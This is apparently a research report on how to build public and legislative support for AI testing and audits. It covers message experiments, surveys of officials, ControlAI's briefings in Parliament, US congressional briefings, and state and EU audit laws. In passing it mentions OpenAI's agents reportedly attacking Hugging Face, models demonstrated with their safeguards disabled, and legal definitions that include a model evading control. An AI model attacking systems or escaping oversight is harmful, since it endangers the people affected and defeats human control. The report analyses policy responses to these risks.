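Researchers tested their messaging advice on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children did well with the least variation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. Those about extinction came last overall, though the theme ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

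This is good evidence about which messages people like when they compare them, but not about which messages change minds. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure opinions before and after, or include a control group that read nothing. The ranking also rests on only three messages per theme. The mental health theme scored poorly mostly because of one line about an AI therapist who "made me doubt what's even real anymore", and without that line it ranked in the middle.

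Even the winning theme may not lead to action. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The idea that harm has to feel personal is also doubtful. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. The top three of the study's 16 concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Scams can feel personal, but misinformation and authoritarian control more obviously harm a whole country than any one reader.

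An experiment that assigns messages at random would be more convincing. Social Change Lab's *How to Mobilize People on AI Risk*, a funding proposal from a British group that studies social movements, planned one with eight conditions in Britain and the United States. The British trial has since taken place, with 3,467 adults. According to second-hand accounts, environmental damage scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is a better measure than asking them whether they would. However, that figure combines all the groups, so it does not show whether any one message produced more signatures. Extinction came last, as it did for Trippenbach and colleagues, but job losses got only a middling score, so "concrete harms" may be too broad a category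 to guide a campaign.

People who favour stating the largest risk plainly argue first that honesty requires it. They say that if experts think AI could kill everyone, a campaign that talks only about jobs hides the main reason for its proposals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats failing to discuss such risks openly as a danger in itself. It cites an argument that climate scientists have systematically understated their estimates for fear of seeming alarmist.

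There is also some evidence that plain warnings change beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The organisers gave 89 people the same survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment of humanity rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

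People who spend an evening on such a book are unusual, though, and these attendees began with far higher estimates than the public gives in polls. The event had no comparison group, and some attendees may have written what the speakers plainly hoped to hear. It shows that newcomers who are willing to listen are not always put off by talk of extinction, but it provides little evidence about people who would never have come.

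Another worry is that such warnings distract people from harms already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about catastrophic risks raised participants' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms.

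Both sides could be right, because they measure different things. Warnings of extinction seem able to change people's beliefs, but people find warnings about everyday harms more compelling or more worth acting on. The same gap between beliefs and priorities appears in Jain's poll, where most voters who expected extinction left AI out of their top two issues.

Neither side has shown that its preferred message leads people to support a particular safety check. Someone angry about losing her job to software may want retraining or a ban on that software, but she has no obvious reason to demand a test of whether a model can help make a virus. Weapons may be a better theme than extinction or jobs for building support for pre-release testing, because such tests check for that danger. The weapons theme scored only modestly overall in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, but it appealed most to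 Trump voters and the oldest participants, some of whom may be hard to reach with other arguments for regulation.

### Has concern about losing control fallen?

Some advocates of everyday messages also say that warnings about losing control of AI are losing their effect. They say the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, found that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If true, this would seriously weaken the case for using such warnings.

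The claim is hard to reconcile with Seismic's own publications. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for its survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, mentions no such fall. It gives 67% as the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. The survey was conducted in June 2025 and cannot show a two-year trend on its own, so the earlier figure must come from another source. Trippenbach and Scala both work for Seismic, and their paper with colleagues cites the same survey as evidence that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60%.

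Comparing two polls on this subject is risky because the results depend heavily on the question and on which answers count as concern. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* gives a headline figure of 85% for American adults in summer 2025, which includes 27% who were only "somewhat" concerned. Counting only "very" and "extremely" concerned gives 58%, and "extremely" alone gives 31%. Comparing the 85% figure from one year with the 58% figure from another would show a large fall even if opinion had not changed.

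Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection of published polls, has 12 questions on superintelligence and loss of control from ten countries, with average agreement of 61.6%. An average over several years could hide a decline, but this one is close to the steady figure that Trippenbach and colleagues give. The supposed fall from 67% to 36% is not evidence about messages unless someone shows that both figures come from the same question put to similar people. Even a real fall would not show that the warnings caused it.

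### The case against regulation

Researchers have done less to test messages from the industry's allies. Most participants in the Maryland consultation still favoured testing after hearing the arguments against it, but they all heard every argument, so the consultation could not measure how any one argument affected support. The AI Policy Institute paired most of its policy options with what it considered the strongest objection and still found majorities for oversight, though an opponent with money to spend on research might have chosen different objections.

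The most important missing experiment would test the argument that regulation will make the United States lose to China. No published study seems to have shown that argument to a random half of its sample and then asked the whole sample about safety checks. The claim that testing rules would burden small firms also seems untested.

In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked people who work in national security to weigh the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI against continued American leadership. Of those who answered, 61% put the chance at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for leadership. So competition with rivals does not seem to settle the question, even for these respondents. However, the survey did not test how they would respond to an argument, and the public may know less about the dangers of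 an AI catastrophe or of losing American leadership.

A useful experiment would have four groups. One would read nothing about China, one would read that testing helps China win the AI race, one would read a rebuttal of that claim, and one would read both the claim and the rebuttal. All four would then say whether they supported a specific rule, such as requiring government experts to test a model for 30 days before release. The fourth group matters because people usually hear both sides of a political debate.

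Persuasion research on other subjects suggests that supporters of testing should raise the China argument themselves and rebut it. Daniel O'Keefe's review *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) found that messages which mention an objection and refute it persuade better than one-sided messages, while those that leave the objection unanswered do worse. A campaign that acknowledges China as a competitor but doesn't answer the argument may therefore do worse than one that never mentions China.

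### Whether effects last, and who can predict them

None of the AI results above includes a follow-up measurement weeks later. The best available guide to whether such effects last is an immigration experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). The experiment, with 5,198 Americans, tested ways to persuade people that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing his students, others argued with a chatbot, and a comparison group watched a video on another subject.

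Immediately afterwards, the teacher's video had raised support by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the chatbot had raised it by 0.36. Five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who came back, the effects were 0.20 and 0.21, a little over half their original size. Chen and colleagues chose the video because it had worked well in earlier research, so an average leaflet about AI audits would probably have a smaller effect.

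Participants in an experiment are paid to pay attention, but outside experiments most people either never see the message or scroll past it. Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary campaign methods cost about $100 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people. At that price, a small group that wants a testing rule could hardly afford to persuade a whole electorate, though it might be able to afford to persuade the voters in one legislator's district.

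Campaigners could spend their money better if they knew in advance which messages would work, but they are bad at predicting this. For *Political Practitioners Poorly Predict Which Messages Persuade the Public* (2024), David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 campaign messages in experiments with more than 67,000 people, then asked political professionals and laypeople to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance, and experience made no meaningful difference.

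One likely reason is that professionals rarely find out whether they were right. An advertisement that gets many clicks or donations looks like a success even if the people who responded already agreed. Professionals also differ from their audience. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that many members of the AI safety community came to the subject through warnings of mortal danger, and may therefore overestimate how strongly such warnings affect others.

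People are also poor judges of what persuades them. Chen and colleagues note that ratings of how persuasive a message seems rarely match its measured effect. This weakens the evidence from any study that asks people to pick the most compelling line, including the study behind the advice to lead with jobs. *UK Compass*, a report on British attitudes to AI based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, tested reactions to five policy messages in real time. Such reactions can help a writer cut a weak sentence, but researchers still need to check what people think afterwards.

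### Informing and manipulating

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a paper about written arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, recommends telling officials and the public the chance that something will happen, such as 10%, rather than the equivalent 90% chance that it won't. The first wording sounds more alarming, and the second may encourage people to take more risk.

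Both statements are true, but choosing one because of the decision it will produce comes close to manipulation, especially if the audience never hears the other. Giving both takes one extra sentence and protects the speaker's credibility, since an official who later hears the other version from a lobbyist may wonder what else the briefing left out.

A message informs people if it helps them to judge a risk or a check more accurately. Most persuasion experiments record only how far opinions moved, so they can't show whether a message informed people. Nobody knows whether the Harvard audience was better informed at 70% than at 50%. The question is worth asking because self-described experts were the only group at the event in which nobody went up.

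Personal stories raise a similar difficulty. The system that Ashkinaze and colleagues built could describe an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance as vividly as one with an even chance. A reader who feels equally close to both learns what each event would be like but not how likely it is, and she needs to know both to decide whether a rule is worth its cost. An experimenter could easily add the probability to the story and check whether readers noticed it.

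An experiment could test more directly whether an appeal for safety checks informs people or only makes them like testing. The experimenter could attach the same appeal for pre-release testing to two descriptions, one of a strict test by independent experts and the other of a sloppy test run by the company itself. An informative appeal would explain what makes a test worth having, so it should raise support for the strict test much more than for the sloppy one. If support for both rose equally, the appeal would have made people like testing without helping them recognise a good test.

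## What lawmakers and officials say in surveys and briefings

Lawmakers hear many of the same appeals as the public, but they can turn those appeals into rules. A member of Congress who calls AI frightening has not committed to any policy. Signing a statement commits her a little, sponsoring a bill that specifies a particular safety check commits her more, and voting for the bill commits her most. Many lawmakers are plainly worried, but it is harder to find out what they would vote for, partly because most surveys about Congress reach staff rather than members, and partly because the people who gave the private briefings wrote most of the accounts of them.

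### Surveys of officials and their staff

One of the more detailed surveys of American officials dates from 2022 and 2023. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from counties, cities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. The increase was largest among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while Democrats went from 75% to 84%.

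The officials also judged which policies would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050. Regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair" had 72% support, while audits of hiring systems for bias had 52%. The regulation item lists three qualities that hardly anyone opposes, without a way to check for them. The audit item includes a check, which may explain its lower support, although some officials may have cared less about hiring. Respondents could stay neutral, so the 52% doesn't mean that nearly half opposed audits.

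Only 30% of these officials felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Their answers are therefore more like those of well-placed citizens than those of people about to write a rule.

Several newer surveys cover people closer to federal power. Penta Group, a Washington consultancy, polled policymakers and senior staff for *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026). HillFaith, a website that covers congressional aides, reported two surveys by the pollster CNCT Capitol Pulse in *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* and *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*. The news outlet Punchbowl News regularly asks senior staff for predictions, as in *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) and the April round of *The Canvass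 Capitol Hill* (2026). One of its questions was about preemption, a federal law that bars states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject.

| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and opinion formers (Penta Group) | 3 February–20 April 2026 | Which three areas most need more federal regulation? | 51% included AI |
| Congressional aides, number unpublished (HillFaith) | By early February 2026 | Who should regulate AI? | 57% federal and state governments together, 37% federal only |
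| Congressional aides, number unpublished (HillFaith) | Undated | Should government or private industry regulate AI first? | 86% government |
| 85 senior congressional staff (Punchbowl News) | 8–26 November 2025 | Will Congress pass preemption of state AI rules in 2026? | 25% likely, 70% unlikely |
| Senior congressional staff (Punchbowl News) | April 2026 | Which three issues will matter most to voters in the midterms? | 6% included AI or data centres |

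None of these questions mentions an audit, a pre-release test or an off switch. In Penta's survey, 51% chose AI, well ahead of cryptocurrencies in second place at 34%, but that group could include officials who wanted a light federal law mainly to override stricter state ones. We also don't know how many of the 2,060 respondents hold office. Congress has only 535 voting members, so even if all of them had answered, they would have made up only about a quarter of the sample.

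The 57% figure needs more caution. Aides could choose a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, federal rules alone, state rules alone or presidential orders, and only the combination was described favorably. The four shares add up to 100%, so aides don't seem to have had the option of being unsure. HillFaith doesn't say how many aides answered or how the pollster found them. Neither does the Institute for Family Studies in *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), which repeated the figure and called it a rare glimpse into the preferences of Congress's 12,000 aides. Without those details, readers can't judge how well the figure represents congressional aides.

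HillFaith says the 86% is the average of 77% among Republican aides and 96% among Democratic aides, so it weights the parties equally regardless of how many aides from each took part. The same article reports 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger aides. The share of all respondents who gave that answer should lie between those two figures, so Democrats probably outnumbered Republicans among those who replied.

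The congressional staff surveyed by Punchbowl were predicting whether preemption would pass, which is different from supporting it. In Republican offices, 38% expected it to pass, compared with 11% in Democratic offices. Some of that gap may reflect hope, though an aide can support a bill and still expect it to fail. Expectations of this kind have been low for years. In the 2024 round of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* attributes that view to "most lawmakers", but it is based on a survey of their staff.

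The last row of the table may matter most for adoption. In the same spring that half of Penta's respondents put AI among the areas most in need of regulation, almost no senior staff expected it to decide votes. They were right about voters, since few people named AI as a top issue in Jain's poll a few weeks later. A member whose aides think this way has a reason to speak about AI but little reason to use a scarce slot on it.

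### Where the parties divide

The broadest source on members of Congress themselves is a database at NOTUS, an American political news site. Anusha Mathur, who compiled it, sorted senators and representatives by their public statements on AI and the bills they had sponsored. She found enough material on 256 of them (though her party totals add up to 255). Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view.

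Penta Group got a similar result when it scored 161 leading candidates in the 2 June 2026 primaries on a scale from −100 ("shut it down") to +100 ("unleash the AI"). Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. Both exercises rely on what politicians choose to say in public, so they do not fully confirm each other.

Mathur contrasts the split in Congress with agreement among voters, but her only example is that most voters in both parties oppose data centres near their homes. Polls on safety checks are better evidence of the contrast. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, for example, Democrats and Republicans equally supported a bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release.

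However, the contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the database records attitudes to AI and the poll records support for a rule. A senator can be enthusiastic about AI and still want it tested. Mathur writes that none of the Republicans she spoke to opposed all regulation. Her classification also mixes attitudes with policy positions, since sponsoring a bill for more safeguards was enough for her to count a member as a critic. Voters divide by party too on general questions, as Annenberg found when it asked whether the government had done too little. Nobody seems to have asked members of Congress and the public the same question about a specific check.

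Mathur emailed members to ask whether she had sorted them correctly. Anxious Democratic press staff called and messaged her, and about a dozen Democrats left the "critical" group. They were 9% of the Democrats in the database, and before they moved, the parties would have looked about equally lopsided. One was Dave Min of California, who had warned that the country might "have a revolution on our hands". Mathur reclassified him as mixed after his office sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the industry's heavy spending on this year's elections affects members of Congress, which may be one reason for the Democrats' caution. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to a more positive label. The database therefore partly reflects how offices wish to be seen. It also leaves out the half of Congress that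 had said too little to classify, where indifference is presumably most common.

Party seems to affect politicians' views on regulating AI more than their expectations of harm. Hatz and colleagues found that Republican and Democratic local officials had similar expectations about most harms and benefits of AI, but Democrats consistently supported regulation more. Members of Congress explain their own divide in different ways. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, blames President Trump's hands-off approach for ending cooperation that had produced a joint task force and 85 recommendations in 2024. Republicans bring up China, and Andy Barr of Kentucky said the issue is partly about it. Lawmakers raise the China argument unprompted, and some Democrats share the worry, but researchers have yet to test the argument on the public.

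Congressional aides do not show the same split, at least on who should regulate. In the survey that HillFaith reported, 57.5% of Republican aides and 57% of Democratic ones wanted a mix of federal and state rules. This may be because aides answering a questionnaire take no public position. The party divide reappears when members take a public position as a group. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), an alliance of left-wing Democrats, surveyed its own members and announced that a supermajority had voted to oppose putting preemption into the annual defence bill. That position concerns who may write AI rules and does not address what the rules should require.

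### Briefing the British Parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has published an unusually full account of its private meetings with lawmakers. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, the adviser who leads the group's parliamentary work, covers 140 introductory briefings held between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

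An earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), describes meetings of about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. They showed the parliamentarian the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads said AI might cause human extinction, rather than making the claim themselves, and let the parliamentarian read the list of signatories. They then explained why engineers cannot fully predict what a trained model will do, and pointed out that companies must prove bridges, medicines and aircraft safe before the public uses them. They also brought press articles and a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, and ended the meeting by asking for a signature.

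García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of those briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly through occasional use of a chatbot, and that few had an aide with time to study it. Many objections came from that limited experience. One staffer, for example, thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Some parliamentarians suspected company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investors, and others thought that a state unable to remove suicide videos from the internet could not possibly manage AI.

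Another objection bears directly on audits. One parliamentarian said that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Someone who believes this would see no need for an outside auditor, and warnings about extinction don't address that belief, because it is about companies rather than machines. García Martínez responded by asking whether boards always prevent harm. An example of a firm that collapsed after its directors had noticed nothing wrong might have been a stronger answer.

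Even people who were convinced did not necessarily know what to do. After one parliamentarian interrupted to say that they could go home "very aware" and still not know how to act, García Martínez began mentioning next steps earlier in the conversation.

Parliamentarians were asked to back a statement of three short paragraphs. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. The staffers and MPs who saw it first predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had backed it by February 2026. The campaign professionals whom Broockman and Kalla tested were similarly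 wrong in their predictions.

The signatures are weaker evidence that MPs worry about extinction than the campaign claims. The sentence that mentions extinction only reports what other people, including Nobel laureates, have said, so a cautious MP could sign it without sharing their view. ControlAI also never tried a version without that word, so as many MPs, or more, might have signed a milder text. The statement does not mention testing, audits or a means of shutting a model down. The campaign has since begun arguing for a prohibition, but the signatures are not evidence of support for that either, except from members who have called for one themselves.

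### How good is the campaign's record?

An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that ControlAI staff helped to found, so the assessment isn't independent. They also gave ControlAI the chance to comment on the draft. They disclose this and invite criticism. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in Westminster, and conclude that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest pace among the campaigns compared, with about three staff and no initial contacts.

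That conclusion depends on adding up MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Westminster's 93 signatories are split almost equally between the two Houses, which makes about 47 MPs. Here are the campaigns for which lgonza and the co-author give a comparable count of MPs, with the yearly rate that follows from their figures:

| Campaign | What MPs backed | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
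| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (from 2005) | A parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge (from 2011) | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| ControlAI (from 2024) | The statement on AI | About 47 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour (from 2020) | A named climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | 35 |

Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited at the same rate as Zero Hour and far more slowly than the other two campaigns. Few MPs had considered its subject, though, whereas the other campaigns began with well-known causes, and the Big Ask had at least three times as many staff working on Parliament. But MPs pass most laws and, unlike peers, answer to voters.

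The assessment also rates ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, and gives publicly backing specific legislation as an example of one. But the statement names no legislation. For a Labour MP, backing it means asking a Labour government to keep its promise, which is uncomfortable but carries little career risk.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the briefings. García Martínez reported in 2025 that one in three lawmakers signed after a meeting, and a year later lgonza and the co-author put the rate at about 48.5%. Applied to the roughly 160 meetings they count, that rate gives about 78 signatures, which would mean that some 47 of the 125 signatories signed without a briefing. This fits García Martínez's account that the first ten names came slowly, but after 40 or 50, existing supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted on the list. Later signatories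 may therefore have been following colleagues, which is a normal way for busy legislators to decide but weak evidence that they weighed the risk.

The 126 parliamentarians briefed were also a self-selected group. They made up roughly 7% of the four legislatures and had agreed to a meeting about AI. Some might have signed a similar statement without a meeting, since AI was in the news throughout, but nobody knows how many. ControlAI could easily test the effect of its briefings by inviting a random half of the remaining MPs this year and the other half next year, then counting how often each half raised AI in debates. Hansard, the official record, covers all MPs, including those who ignored the invitation.

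In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which was a harder test of MPs' commitment than the statement. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an AI emergency, a power close to a shutdown requirement. According to lgonza and the co-author, 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Even if all 11 had signed the statement, they would be under a quarter of its eventual signatories. Some of the other signatories may never have been asked to co-sponsor, and MPs who didn't co-sponsor the amendment might still vote for it. The House had not considered it by early May, so there was no vote to compare with the signatures.

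The people who write government bills hear more often from industry. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author count 314 ministerial meetings on AI at the British technology department, with nearly nine industry participants for every one from outside industry. ControlAI had no ministerial meetings there in that period. lgonza and the co-author rightly warn against comparing ministerial meetings directly with briefings of backbenchers. Still, parliamentarians persuaded by one talk on AI's dangers will be questioning ministers who have heard a great deal about growth.

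### Alarm on Capitol Hill

American offices seem to start from a similar position. García Martínez quotes an advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who met a member of Congress who didn't know that engineers can't just look up how a language model reaches its answers, and a district office director who wanted help explaining what a data centre is. Advocates remember such stories because they show why advocates are needed, but Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* also describes a gap between what members and staff know and what they need to know, and a reliance on industry briefings to fill it.

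At a House roundtable on 16 April 2026, lawmakers raised concerns about AI that were not yet tied to a proposal. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced by the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes the event, which brought a subcommittee together with executives and academics. One member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about pornographic fakes, and a third about military AI that might refuse to use lethal force on moral grounds. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract it.

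Here Min made the remark about revolution that first earned him the label "critical". The members quoted from both parties voiced fears, but these call for different remedies. Tests for dangerous abilities would not stop civil servants from being careless, and a member who fears that weapons will be too restrained may want fewer safeguards in the model. Counting all these members as worried about AI would suggest a coalition that doesn't exist. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible guardrails in place.

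Six days later, the House Homeland Security Committee and a Department of Homeland Security research centre invited every House member to a closed briefing. Members could try AI models with their safeguards disabled and saw how such models might help a terrorist or a hacker, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he saw "very scary". In Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), he also says that guardrails are needed and that Congress should work with industry to keep children safe.

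A live demonstration avoids the chicken-recipe problem because people see the ability for themselves, but it doesn't settle which remedy they should choose. A demonstration of a model without safeguards can be used to argue for testing how easily people can remove them, but also for tighter rules on releasing models or for more counterterrorism police. The public reactions came from members who chose to speak to reporters, and frightened members are probably more likely to do so than bored ones.

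The presenter can influence which lesson people draw. In May, Anthropic executives showed the same committee how the company's model Mythos finds weaknesses in software, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). The committee concluded in *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) that federal agencies urgently need to be able to use advanced American models for defence. That may be right, and acting on it would bring Anthropic customers. The committee's summary of the lesson does not include another possible response, an independent examination of Mythos. Companies make such presentations regularly. OpenAI said it had briefed several Senate and House committees in one week in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

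Policymakers also learn about AI by using it. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that in Penta's survey, 69% of Republican policymakers used AI daily, compared with 57% of Democrats, while 13% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans avoided it at work. The survey can't show whether using AI makes people relaxed about it or whether relaxed people use it more.

Concern grew over the summer, and lawmakers made specific proposals. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, people inside Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity, and a House Democrat called for Congress to act "with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Five days after Solender's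 article, Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced an appeal to House leaders from members of both parties (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

The appeal went to the leaders because they largely decide whether the House votes on a safety check. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had already released a draft law on frontier models, nearly 270 pages long, in June. On 29 September, Speaker Mike Johnson stood beside the president and the heads of several AI companies at the White House. He promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

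## Which testing and audit rules governments have adopted

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026, so the binding American rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Only Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. No American law requires a frontier developer to let the government test a model before release.

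These rules require far less than people tell pollsters they want. In Verasight's June survey, for example, 89% of adults supported independent review before deployment. Support for testing was already about as high in February 2024, when the University of Maryland first asked about it, yet seven months later California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required audits. Support was high both when an audit rule failed and when one passed, so it can't explain the different outcomes, which had more to do with the bills' contents and the bargaining over them.

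### Three state laws and a European code

| Measure | Who checks | Duty | Who is covered | Start | Maximum penalty | For and against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Private auditors | Mandatory | Developers of the largest, costliest models | None | Liability for harm or imminent threats | For: Anthropic, hesitantly. Against: much of Silicon Valley | Vetoed, September 2024 |
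| California SB 53 | No outside checker | Mandatory disclosure | Large frontier developers, with lighter duties for smaller ones | January 2026 | $1 million | For: Anthropic. Against: trade groups | Law, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside checker | Mandatory disclosure | As in SB 53 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | For: Alex Bores, its Assembly author. Against: Leading the Future, an industry-funded political group | Law, December 2025 |
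| Illinois SB 315 | Private auditor, hired by the developer | Mandatory, every year | As in SB 53; audits for large developers only | Audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | For: OpenAI, Anthropic. Against: TechNet, a trade group | Law, July 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Private auditors on a state register | Audits voluntary, registration mandatory | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Registration duty from January 2029 | Removal from the register | For: OpenAI. Against: TechNet, Business Software Alliance | Law, September 2026 |
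| EU code of practice | Independent outside evaluators | Voluntary code under a binding law | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | August 2025 | Under the law, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google. Against: Meta | In force |

The three state disclosure laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a core template. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a large developer as a company that makes such models and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier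 AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three, the incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer in Illinois therefore probably couldn't excuse dangerous help by arguing, as the developer of Beam did, that its model adds little to what open-weight models already offer.

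An earlier version of California's SB 53 also had an audit clause, which would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. The final law has no such duty. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the earlier version and lists three more California bills, on health care and chatbots, that lost audit clauses as they moved through the legislature. One became law, the governor vetoed another, and the third was still pending in July 2026.

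Sources disagree about whether New York's law requires audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that a New York developer needs a single audit when it first becomes large enough to qualify. Latham & Watkins compares the laws provision by provision and finds no audit requirement in New York's, and Davis Wright Tremaine also describes audits as a requirement that Illinois added. The law firms are more likely to be right.

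The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signatories must test these models themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Illinois responded to the same shortage of evaluators by postponing the requirement.

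The penalties differ more than the duties. The maximum fine in Illinois is $3 million, which is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the state counts as large and trivial for the leading developers. The European maximum is at least five times as high for that smallest company and grows with turnover.

### What Washington has signed and what it has only proposed

| Measure | Who checks | Duty | Sanction | Main backers | Position in December 2026 |
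|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days | Voluntary | None | President Trump | In effect |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal and external auditors | Voluntary | None | Trump and six company heads | Signed |
| Great American AI Act | Private bodies with a federal licence, twice a year | Mandatory for large developers | Referral to the attorney general | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft |
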